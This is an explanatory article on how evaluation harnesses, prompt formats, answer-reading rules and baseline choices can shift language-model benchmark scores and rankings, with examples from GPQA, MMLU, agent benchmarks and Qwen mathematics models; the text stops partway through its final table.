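# Hidden model-specific assumptions in AI evaluation harnesses, prompt formats and reward settings

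## How a test setup can favour one model over another

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks are the usual way to compare large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers, companies and governments rely on the results to track AI progress. A published result normally names only the model and the benchmark, but producing it also takes software that gives the model each task, supplies any tools and memory, applies the stopping rules and reads the answer. This software is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold.

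The same model can score differently under different harnesses. If a change of harness raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same. But some design choices suit one model's usual behaviour better than another's, and these are model-specific assumptions. They are easy to overlook because the harness's author may have tried it on only one model, and because results tables present the whole score as the model's own.

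### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond is a convenient example because it is simple. It has 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. PhD-level experts score only 65%, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one public version of the test.

*Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, code published by tadamcz, contains every step between a question and a score. Each record holds a question, one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The program shuffles the four answers and stores the letter of the correct one. It then inserts the question and answers into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question. The template includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line that contains the word "ANSWER" and a letter.

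The program then sends the text to the model. It can also send a system message, which is a standing instruction that precedes the question, and a temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word. The model writes out its reasoning and answer, and another piece of code finds the answer line, extracts the letter and compares it with the correct one. The program runs the whole test 16 times, which produces 3,168 marked answers, and the score is their average.

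A model can lose points because of how the harness reads its answer. A model that solves a problem but ends with "so the third option is right" may get no credit, because the code is looking for a letter. OpenAI's *simple-evals* library, which contains the code behind the company's own benchmark numbers, has a footnote about an adjustment to the pattern that finds GPQA answers. Other harnesses ignore what the model would write and take the option to which it assigns the highest probability. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) compared 12 models and found that four of them could rank first, depending on defensible choices about scoring, option order and prompt format.

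### One science test in four libraries

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared the code for GPQA-Diamond in four public libraries. All four used the same questions but differed in most other respects.

| Library | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer, lists the options, ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 |
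| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for a letter as the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for the same last line as simple-evals, without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

In simple-evals, the system message depends on the model. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 receive the sentence about a helpful assistant, models based on ChatGPT receive another message, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet receive a long one, and reasoning models receive none. At least part of this variation is practical. According to the simple-evals documentation, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models do not support a system prompt, so no single message could have been used for every model. The arrangement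 may well be fair if each model gets roughly the conditions it would meet in use, but it may also help some models more than others, and the list of messages is not enough to tell which is the case.

The results table in the same documentation has a related weakness. It lists OpenAI's own runs beside scores that other developers reported, and marks the prompts for the latter as "unknown". On GPQA, it gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 53.1. Comparing these scores means comparing the setups as well as the models, and the table doesn't specify the prompt used for Claude.

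Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the test with the same implementation. By a rough calculation, the standard error for a single pass through 198 questions at 77% accuracy is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points, so two scores six points apart may differ by chance.

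Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like GPQA, though it mattered more for earlier models. In a separate comparison, it found that most developers' reported GPQA scores are close to its own independent results. This is reassuring about GPQA, but the gpt-oss experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a setup favours one model over another. Testing that requires running at least two models through at least two setups.

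### Agents and rewards

A test setup involves more choices when the model works as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two layers of software. An evaluation harness issues the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, while an agent harness enables the model to act as an agent. Both layers affect the score, and "harness" without a qualifier covers both.

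An agent harness runs a model in a loop. It sends the model a text containing the task, a description of the tools and some record of what has happened so far. The model replies, often with a request to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when a limit on time, steps or cost is reached. A grader then checks the outcome. For a programming task, it usually runs tests on the final code.

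*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a control system. At step t the agent has a state sₜ, which includes its full record and any stored memory. The harness turns the state into a context c(sₜ), and the model chooses its action aₜ from that context alone. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the harness computes the next state sₜ₊₁ from sₜ, aₜ and oₜ. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in the context, so if the harness drops an early discovery from c(sₜ), the model has to do without it, however capable it is.

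Memory rules, retries and stopping rules are part of the test conditions, just as the prompt is. Whether they suit a model depends on its native disposition, meaning what it tends to do because of its training, such as answering in a certain format or solving mathematics by writing code.

Training uses settings of this sort too. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic and games among the fields where such checks are possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that for open-ended helpfulness, developers mostly have to use a second model, trained on human preferences or labels, to score answers. Whoever designs a checkable reward decides what counts as a pass, and that decision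 can fit one model's habits better than another's, just as an answer reader can.

### The interaction between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues write B(M,H) for the benchmark score of model M under harness H. Take two models, A and B, and two harnesses, H1 and H2. (The B in front of the brackets stands for the score, the B inside them for a model.) A model-specific assumption is present when

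B(A,H1) − B(B,H1) ≠ B(A,H2) − B(B,H2).

The left side is A's lead over B under H1, and the right side is A's lead under H2. Statisticians call the difference between the two leads an interaction. Rearranging the terms shows that moving from H2 to H1 benefits A by a different amount than it benefits B. The formula does not show which harness is at fault, since H1 may overstate A's ability or H2 may understate it.

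The scores in the following table are invented.

| Invented scores, harness favours a model | H1 | H2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 58% | 65% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| A's lead | +12 | −12 | 0 |

The models tie when averaged over both harnesses. A tester who used only H1 would report that A is clearly better, and a tester who used only H2 would report that B is. The interaction is 12 − (−12) = 24 points. In the next table, also invented, the harness has an equally strong effect on each model, and there is no interaction.

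| Invented scores, harness lifts both equally | H1 | H2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Model B | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| A's lead | +6 | +6 | +6 |

Here H1 adds 12 points to either model's score, and both testers would agree that A leads by six. A third case, in which A leads by 12 points under one harness and by two under the other, is harder to notice than those in the two tables. A still leads under both harnesses, but the size of its lead depends on the harness, which matters to anyone deciding whether A is worth a higher price.

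The same idea applies to each cell in a larger grid of models and harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, subtracts the model's average and the harness's average from each score, then adds back the overall average. The remainder is the part of the score that neither the model nor the harness explains alone. For model A under H1 in the first invented table, it is 72 − 65 − 66 + 65 = 6 points. In the second table, it is zero in every cell. Zhang and colleagues summarise a whole grid by splitting the variance of its scores into variance between models, variance between harnesses, and variance from the interaction between the two. A ranking describes the models themselves only if the interaction variance is small compared with the variance between models.

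A real case resembles the first invented table. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in several harnesses, including on 63 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude therefore leads by 7.94 percentage points in OpenHands and trails by 30.16 in PI, an interaction of about 38 points. The trajectories contain one clue to GPT's success in PI. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the run for good. GPT sets explicit time limits on most of its commands there, so the lack of a default should do it little harm.

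An interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than any one of them. If the four errors are independent and of similar size, its standard error is twice that of a single score, which would be about six points on a single pass through GPQA-Diamond. By the same rough estimate, the standard error of Li and colleagues' 38-point interaction is about 12 points. That interaction is well outside the noise, but Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands, taken alone, is not. There is better evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the harness than that Claude would win again in OpenHands.

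A model that already scores 96% can gain at most four points from a better harness, while one that scores 60% can gain up to forty. Unequal gains near the top of the scale may therefore reflect this limit and have little to do with which model the harness suits.

### Validity and comparability

An unsuitable harness can undermine a benchmark's validity by making the score misstate what the model can do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 21.1% required answers in specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for a model. A chemistry test with such a requirement measures both chemistry and formatting, and a low score does not show which the model got wrong.

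The other harm is to comparability, because the order of the models, or the distance between them, depends on the setup. A test can lack validity and still compare models fairly. In the second invented table, for example, H2 may lack a tool that both models need, so both scores understate ability but A's lead is intact. Conversely, each of Li and colleagues' scores may accurately describe one model in one harness, yet the scores don't support a ranking of the two models. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's score is well defined only as a property of the agent, including its harness.

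Whether a score is valid also depends on what it is used to claim. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which reproduced four benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 74% to 38% on MatSciBench, a materials science test, when it loses access to tools. The lower score may be an accurate measure of what o4-mini can work out unaided, but it is far too low as a measure of how useful the model would be to an engineer with a computer. Because the figures cover only one model, they don't show whether the missing tools would have changed a ranking.

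Testers who want to know what a model is capable of have to work on elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. They may rewrite instructions, add tools or allow more time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends shared conditions for controlled comparisons but warns that a standardized harness, which is the same for every model, can understate capability if it lacks features that help a model with the task. Epoch AI, by contrast, warns that tailoring the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages testers to keep adjusting until the score rises.

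### Why the same setup need not suit every model equally

Using the same harness for every model prevents testers from working harder on behalf of a favourite, but the harness can still reflect the models that were available when it was written. According to the *simple-evals* documentation, prompts that include worked examples or ask the model to play an expert are left over from testing base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and models that followed instructions poorly. A tester who uses such a prompt for every model today treats them all alike, but with a prompt designed for an older kind of model.

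A rule applied equally to all models can also affect mostly one of them. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action several times, which is a sensible way to avoid wasting money. Li and colleagues tested five models under this rule. It ended 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without a required part. On one task, Kimi had completed its design but sent the faulty command four times, so OpenHands ended the run before any code was written. The same design passed in two other harnesses. Malformed commands are arguably a real defect that should lower Kimi's score, but it is harder to say by how much, since the other harnesses gave it a chance to recover.

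Helpful features can affect models just as unevenly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a harness that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

Testing models under "the same" conditions can mean using the same value for every model or applying the same rule to each. On its benchmarking site, Epoch AI uses an empty system prompt for all models but runs each model at its developer's default temperature, so the temperature can differ between models. By default, simple-evals uses a temperature of 0.5 for all models. This is just as uniform, but it moves some models further from their usual conditions than others.

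The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends always marking answers by the same criteria but allows the prompt to differ between models, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

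There is some evidence that how well a test setup suits a model changes rankings even on ordinary tests. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models under five prompting methods and found that the best-performing prompt raised average accuracy by 6%. OpenAI's o3 Mini, a reasoning model, gained less than the others, and the order of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimizing the prompts changed the ranking. Its evidence is weaker because it did not name the models or repeat the optimization to see how much the results vary by chance. It also did not test one model's optimized prompt on the others, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from prompts that fit a particular model and how much from prompts that were simply better written.

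## Multiple-choice tests: how the answer is read decides who wins

A harness can favour one model over another even on a multiple-choice test, where the questions and options are fixed and each question has one correct answer. A language model directly outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the harness has to turn those probabilities into a choice between the options. The two usual methods, likelihood scoring and generation scoring, can rank the same models differently.

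### One question, two kinds of scoring

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a test of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. For example, the correct answer to a question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell is option A, a transporter protein called GLUT4.

With generation scoring, the harness shows the model the question and the four lettered options, lets it write a reply, and searches the reply for a letter. A strict parser accepts "A" but rejects an answer given in words without its letter, such as "GLUT4 carries it in".

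With likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. In the most common version, the cloze format, the harness shows the question followed by "Answer:" and leaves out the list of options. It then computes how probable each option's text would be as the continuation. The probability of a whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the harness adds up their logarithms:

ln P(a|q) = ln P(t₁|q) + ln P(t₂|q,t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ|q,t₁,…,tₙ₋₁)

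Here q is the question and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of option a. Each extra token lowers the sum, so long options are at a disadvantage. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes three common corrections. A harness can divide the sum by the option's number of tokens, divide it by the number of characters, or subtract the log-probability of the same option after a bare "Answer:" with no question. The third correction, a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), compensates for options that contain rare words.

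In the following table, the token counts and probabilities are invented. The highest value in each of the last four columns is in bold.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | ln P(a\|q) | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 8 | 37 | −12.0 | −1.50 | −0.32 | **+22.0** |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 6 | 31 | −8.4 | **−1.40** | **−0.27** | +11.6 |
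| C. via hexokinase | 5 | 14 | **−8.0** | −1.60 | −0.57 | +14.0 |
| D. via monocarbylic acid transporters | 8 | 34 | −16.0 | −2.00 | −0.47 | +11.0 |

The uncorrected sum selects C, the shortest option. Both length corrections select B, which consists of common words, and only PMI selects A. The choice of rule matters less on real benchmarks. Gu and colleagues picked one rule for each of ten benchmarks, and on average that rule scored within about a point of the best rule for each model.

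Likelihood scoring suits base models, which are trained only to continue text. A question followed by its answer resembles their training documents, whereas picking a letter from a list is a separate skill. Gu and colleagues tracked one base model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, its MMLU score was at chance in the letter format but already above chance in the cloze format. After that, the letter format gave the higher score and the cloze score levelled off.

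Chat-trained models, which have had further training in replying to people, may open with "The correct answer is" or an explanation. The probability of a bare option straight after "Answer:" is then the probability of a reply they would seldom give. The cloze format also doesn't show the model the other options, so a choice such as "none of the above" is meaningless. And evaluators can't get probabilities from many commercial models, so they can only use generation scoring.

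### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, placed Falcon-40B above Meta's LLaMA-65B. It gave LLaMA an MMLU score far below the one in Meta's own paper. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, ran MMLU without special prompting and found LLaMA ahead, according to Analytics India Magazine.

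Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to three programs for the same test. All three listed the options and put five solved examples before each question. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token. HELM, a Stanford harness, took the token the model would write. If that token was "Zygote", the model got no mark, even if the correct letter was more probable than the other three letters. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

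| MMLU score (%) | HELM: letter written | Original: most probable letter | EleutherAI: most probable full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points in the original program but trails it by 3.9 in EleutherAI's, a change of 11.7 points. With 14,000 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain this. When they had to choose a letter, the weakest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Full-answer scoring raised their scores and greatly lowered those of the strongest models.

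Some of LLaMA's loss may have been due to a bug. Leaderboard users discussed a problem in how the old code split text into tokens that particularly disadvantaged LLaMA models. Volunteers then rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

Hugging Face considered whether the fairest program would be the one with the highest average score. It named the original program, although HELM's average over the eight models tested was slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. It also warned that restricting a model to four letters, as the original program does, gives it a hint that may help weaker models too much. HELM continued to require models to write a letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a new round of tests that used the same prompts for every model except Claude.

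The leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which models write out their solutions. The harness cut off each answer at the first colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

### Wording, punctuation and rank

Scores can also change a great deal when the scoring method stays the same. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that varies only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found differences of up to 76 points on some tasks, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues that covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. In that study, rewording the instructions changed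 the models' ranking as well as their scores. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) altered the setup behind a public leaderboard and saw models move by several places.

A prompt can help one model and harm another. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) reports that, on a visual pattern task, a prompt that described the model as an expert raised the accuracy of InternVL 8B by 12.7 points and lowered that of the smaller InternVL 2B by 20.3. A tester who chose this prompt because it worked on the larger model would have exaggerated the difference between the two by 33 points.

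### OLMES: each model in its better format

Gu and colleagues' OLMES, a standard for testing base models, addresses this problem. It collects published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and shows that they came from different formats under the same test name. In the cloze format, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2%, so the two looked about equal. With lettered options, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

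Gu and colleagues then ran 15 base models in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored near chance with lettered options but above it in the cloze format. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with lettered options and only 69.0% in the cloze format. Neither format suited the whole range of models, because each understated what some of them knew.

OLMES therefore requires testers to run every model in both formats and keep the higher score, so the reported scores of two models may come from different formats. It fixes the other details, including the exact prompt, five solved examples and the correction for length. Taking the higher of two noisy scores rewards luck slightly, but the effect is small compared with a 25-point difference between formats. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses the same rule for its multiple-choice tests of the OLMo 2 models.

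OLMES left open how to read the written answers of chat-trained models.

### Twelve chat-trained models under 26 setups

In August 2026, Parupudi compared 12 open models of that kind from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the best continuation of a passage) and TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions).

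Parupudi varied the prompt template, the order of the options and the scoring method. Four templates asked for a written answer, three with lettered options and one with numbered options. Each template ran with six option orders, for a total of 24 configurations. Two more configurations used likelihood scoring in the cloze format, with slightly different wording. The reference configuration used plain letters, the original order and a written answer. All the models ran at temperature zero.

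| Model | Reference rank | Reference score (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | First places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 1 | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 | 16 |
| llama3.3-70b | 2 | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 | 1 |
| gemma4-12b | 5 | 80.0 | 28.4 | 81.0 | 0 |
| qwen3-14b | 6 | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 | 8 |
| llama3.1-8b | 10 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 64.5 | 0 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 11 | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 | 1 |
| llama3.2-3b | 12 | 54.7 | 39.5 | 60.8 | 0 |

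Four models came first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Gemma4-31b, the best model in the reference configuration, had the widest range of scores, and its lowest was only about six points better than guessing. It dropped to ninth and tenth place in the two likelihood configurations. Mixtral-8x7b rose from 11th place to first in one of those two. Its own score fell slightly, to 60.5%, but the models that had ranked above it lost much more.

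Whether gemma4-31b or qwen3-14b scored higher depended on whether the test used letters or digits. Gemma won in all six option orders with plain letters, by 158 to 206 questions, and Qwen won in all six with digits, by 91 to 292. In the original order, Gemma led by 8.1 points with letters and trailed by at least 2.5 with digits, a swing of more than 10 points.

Parupudi counted the questions that a model still answered correctly when only the option order, the template or the scoring method changed. On average, models answered 60% of all questions correctly under every order, 40% under every template and 31% under both scoring methods. Test designers who shuffle the options but don't explain their choice of scoring method may therefore be controlling the smaller source of variation.

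### What the 26 setups can establish

The count of four winners is less certain than the change of winner between letters and digits. Llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b each won only one configuration, by one question and three questions respectively, so either could easily have finished second. Both wins came from likelihood scoring, which was used in only two of the 26 configurations. Parupudi built the TruthfulQA questions so that the correct answer always came first in the original order. Without TruthfulQA, mixtral-8x7b loses its first place and three winners remain. Gemma4-31b's fall to ninth or tenth place is much harder to attribute to chance.

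The two likelihood configurations may also be a poor example of likelihood scoring. Parupudi divided each log-probability by the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues compared four scoring rules on 15 base models, and this rule was not the best for any model on MMLU or HellaSwag. The cloze format also removes the list of options, so comparing it with written answers changes the prompt as well as how the harness reads the model's choice.

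A more serious problem is that Parupudi counts unreadable answers as wrong. The models could write at most eight tokens, and the answer reader looked for a standalone letter or digit. A reply that began "Based on the information in the question" would use most of those tokens without giving an answer. The plain-letter template ends with "Answer with the letter only:", while the numbered one ends with "Answer (1-4):", so switching to digits also removed the instruction to give only the answer. Even the winner, qwen3-14b, scored only 60% to 63% with digits, against 80% in the reference configuration. Numbering the options probably didn't affect its knowledge of science, but the published scores don't show how much of the drop came from unreadable replies.

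The letter reader could also mistake the word "a" for an answer, because it converted the reply to capitals before looking for A, B, C or D as a separate word. A reply containing "This is a question about" would count as a choice of option A. How often this happened is unknown. Parupudi released a count of unreadable replies for each question and proposes that future work separate what a model knows from whether it follows the format. Until someone does so, the change of winner shows that the setup favours some models, but not whether they gain by following the format or by answering correctly under it.

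Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and fragile otherwise. Two models next to each other in the reference ranking are practically tied on the questions that are robust for both, and fragile questions account for 95.7% of the difference between them on average. Parupudi concludes that answers to robust questions do not support the order of the models.

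Much of this follows from the strict definition. On average, only 154 questions (4.2% of the test) are robust for both models in a pair, with a range of 72 to 336. If a pair's difference were spread evenly over all the questions, 95.8% of it would fall on fragile ones. The reported average is almost the same, though one pair that differs by only three questions pulls it down. Pooled across all pairs, the differences add up to about 1,225 questions, of which 99.7% are fragile. Only four are robust, compared with about 53 under an even spread.

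Robust differences are unsurprisingly rare, because one model must answer the question correctly in all 26 configurations and the other must get it wrong in all 26. If a model has an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly in each configuration, the chance that it is wrong every time is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. A real difference in ability would usually mean that one model is right more often than the other, and the definition classes nearly all such questions as fragile.

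Mixtral-8x7b and llama3.2-3b are the last pair in the ranking. Mixtral-8x7b leads by 8.2 points in the reference configuration, and llama3.2-3b doesn't outscore it in any of the 26 configurations. Yet by Parupudi's measure, fragile questions account for 100% of the difference between them. The number of reversals is better evidence about whether a ranking depends on the harness. Gemma4-12b and qwen3-14b, which are almost equal in the reference configuration, change places in 21 of the others. A typical configuration reverses about 29% of the 66 possible pairs of models.

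Parupudi raises a related concern about shortened benchmarks, which save money by keeping only the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 most discriminating questions were fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for the whole test. Shortening the test to 100 random questions raised the average number of winners from four to 5.1, and using the 100 most discriminating questions raised it to 5.7, so most of the increase comes from having fewer questions.

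Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable, or that the effects would be the same size in the leading commercial models, which the study did not include. The tests had no solved examples, left no room for written reasoning, and did not cover open-ended answers, programming or work by agents.

### When a better reader removes the difference

If the method of reading answers causes much of the variation, a more flexible method should reduce it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On the multiple-choice tests, it compared likelihood scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

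On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% with likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation of its scores was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. The order of the models also varied less across templates with the judge. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

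The improvement was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Human markers checked Gemma's answers to 50 of those questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Some of the sensitivity to templates on hard questions evidently comes from the model changing its answer, which no method of reading the answers can fix.

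A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the resulting rankings were as steady as the judge's. The benefit comes from recognising a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports the opposite problem in its own harness, which gave credit only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Five small models scored 71% to 90% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary prompts, but only 10% to 20% when the prompt asked them to reason first. Changing only how the harness read the answers largely restored the scores.

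Another effect in the same study is harder to attribute to how the answers were read. Moving the instruction away from the sentence that the model had to classify lowered accuracy for all five models, but by very different amounts. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, Gemma-3-4B fell from 92.3% to 48.8% and Phi-4-mini from 92.1% to 86.0%, widening the gap between them from 0.2 to 37.2 points. The move made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

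### Reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering may be less sensitive to wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It used three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert and a method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Neither the choice of prompt nor shuffling the options made a significant difference for any model. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4's between 97.8% and 98.0%.

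Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help, though a bad one could still have lowered them. Two small models scored only 57% to 63%, and their totals also barely changed. But a total can stay stable while many individual answers change. Shuffling the options changed whether these two models were right on 25% to 30% of the questions, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether reasoning models obey instructions about how to write their reasoning, and found that rewording the prompt made no significant difference for the three models in that comparison. Epoch AI also found small differences for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Together, these results suggest that wording matters less for capable reasoning models on simple tests than the earlier studies imply.

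The main counterexample is a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the prompt sensitivity of ten models, and this one had the widest spread on all five benchmarks. Its best and worst prompts were 92 points apart on SST-2 and 57 points apart on ARC-Challenge. When Ku tested the same model on the LSAT with three prompts, its scores were only 1.3 points apart. Ku's answer reader looked for the letter the model had selected, while Karmakar and Chatterjee's multiple-choice reader required the letter at the start of the reply or its last line, a poor fit for a model that reasons before it answers. The questions and prompts also differed, so the reader may not fully explain the difference, but the model's sensitivity to prompts clearly depends on the test.

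## Qwen mathematics models: prompt templates that lowered the starting score

Researchers usually judge training by testing the model before and after, and the claimed gain is the final score minus the baseline score from before training. Even when both tests use the same harness, training can change how well the model suits it. If a prompt template works badly with the untrained model and training teaches the model to cope with it, the gain includes points that a better template would have added without training.

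In 2025 this became a dispute about Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of open models for mathematics. Many groups used its base models to study reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and several reported large gains from surprisingly little training data or feedback.

### Two baselines for one model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model and test. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's default system message, which tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box (the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`). Hochlehnert and colleagues chose sampling settings and a template to suit each model.

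After reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward, Shao and colleagues' model scored 78.5%. The gain depends on which baseline is subtracted:

78.5 − 49.4 = 29.1 points

78.5 − 64.3 = 14.2 points

The lower baseline doubles the gain. The second subtraction is also not a fair measurement, because its two scores come from different harnesses. If Hochlehnert and colleagues' harness added 15 points to every model's score, the trained model would score about 93% in it, and the gain would still be 29 points. Settling the matter requires scores for both versions of the model in both harnesses.

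The closest available evidence comes from other models trained from the same base models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero, which other groups had trained by reinforcement learning.

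| Base model | Tested by | MATH-500 before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Shao and colleagues | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 12.2 to 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wang and colleagues | 36.0 | 73.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 51.7 | 73.5 | 21.8 |

For both base models, the baseline scores differ by about 15 points between setups, while the scores after training differ by at most two. The trained models also differ between setups, so this isn't a clean test. Still, this is the pattern to expect if the setups in the disputed papers mainly lowered the untrained models' scores.

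### The same question with and without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the template directly in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave two Qwen base models the MATH-500 questions in four ways, at temperature zero and with a 3,000-token limit. The Qwen template consists of Qwen's chat markers and the default system message. The R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks between one pair of markers and answers between another.

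| MATH-500 score (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
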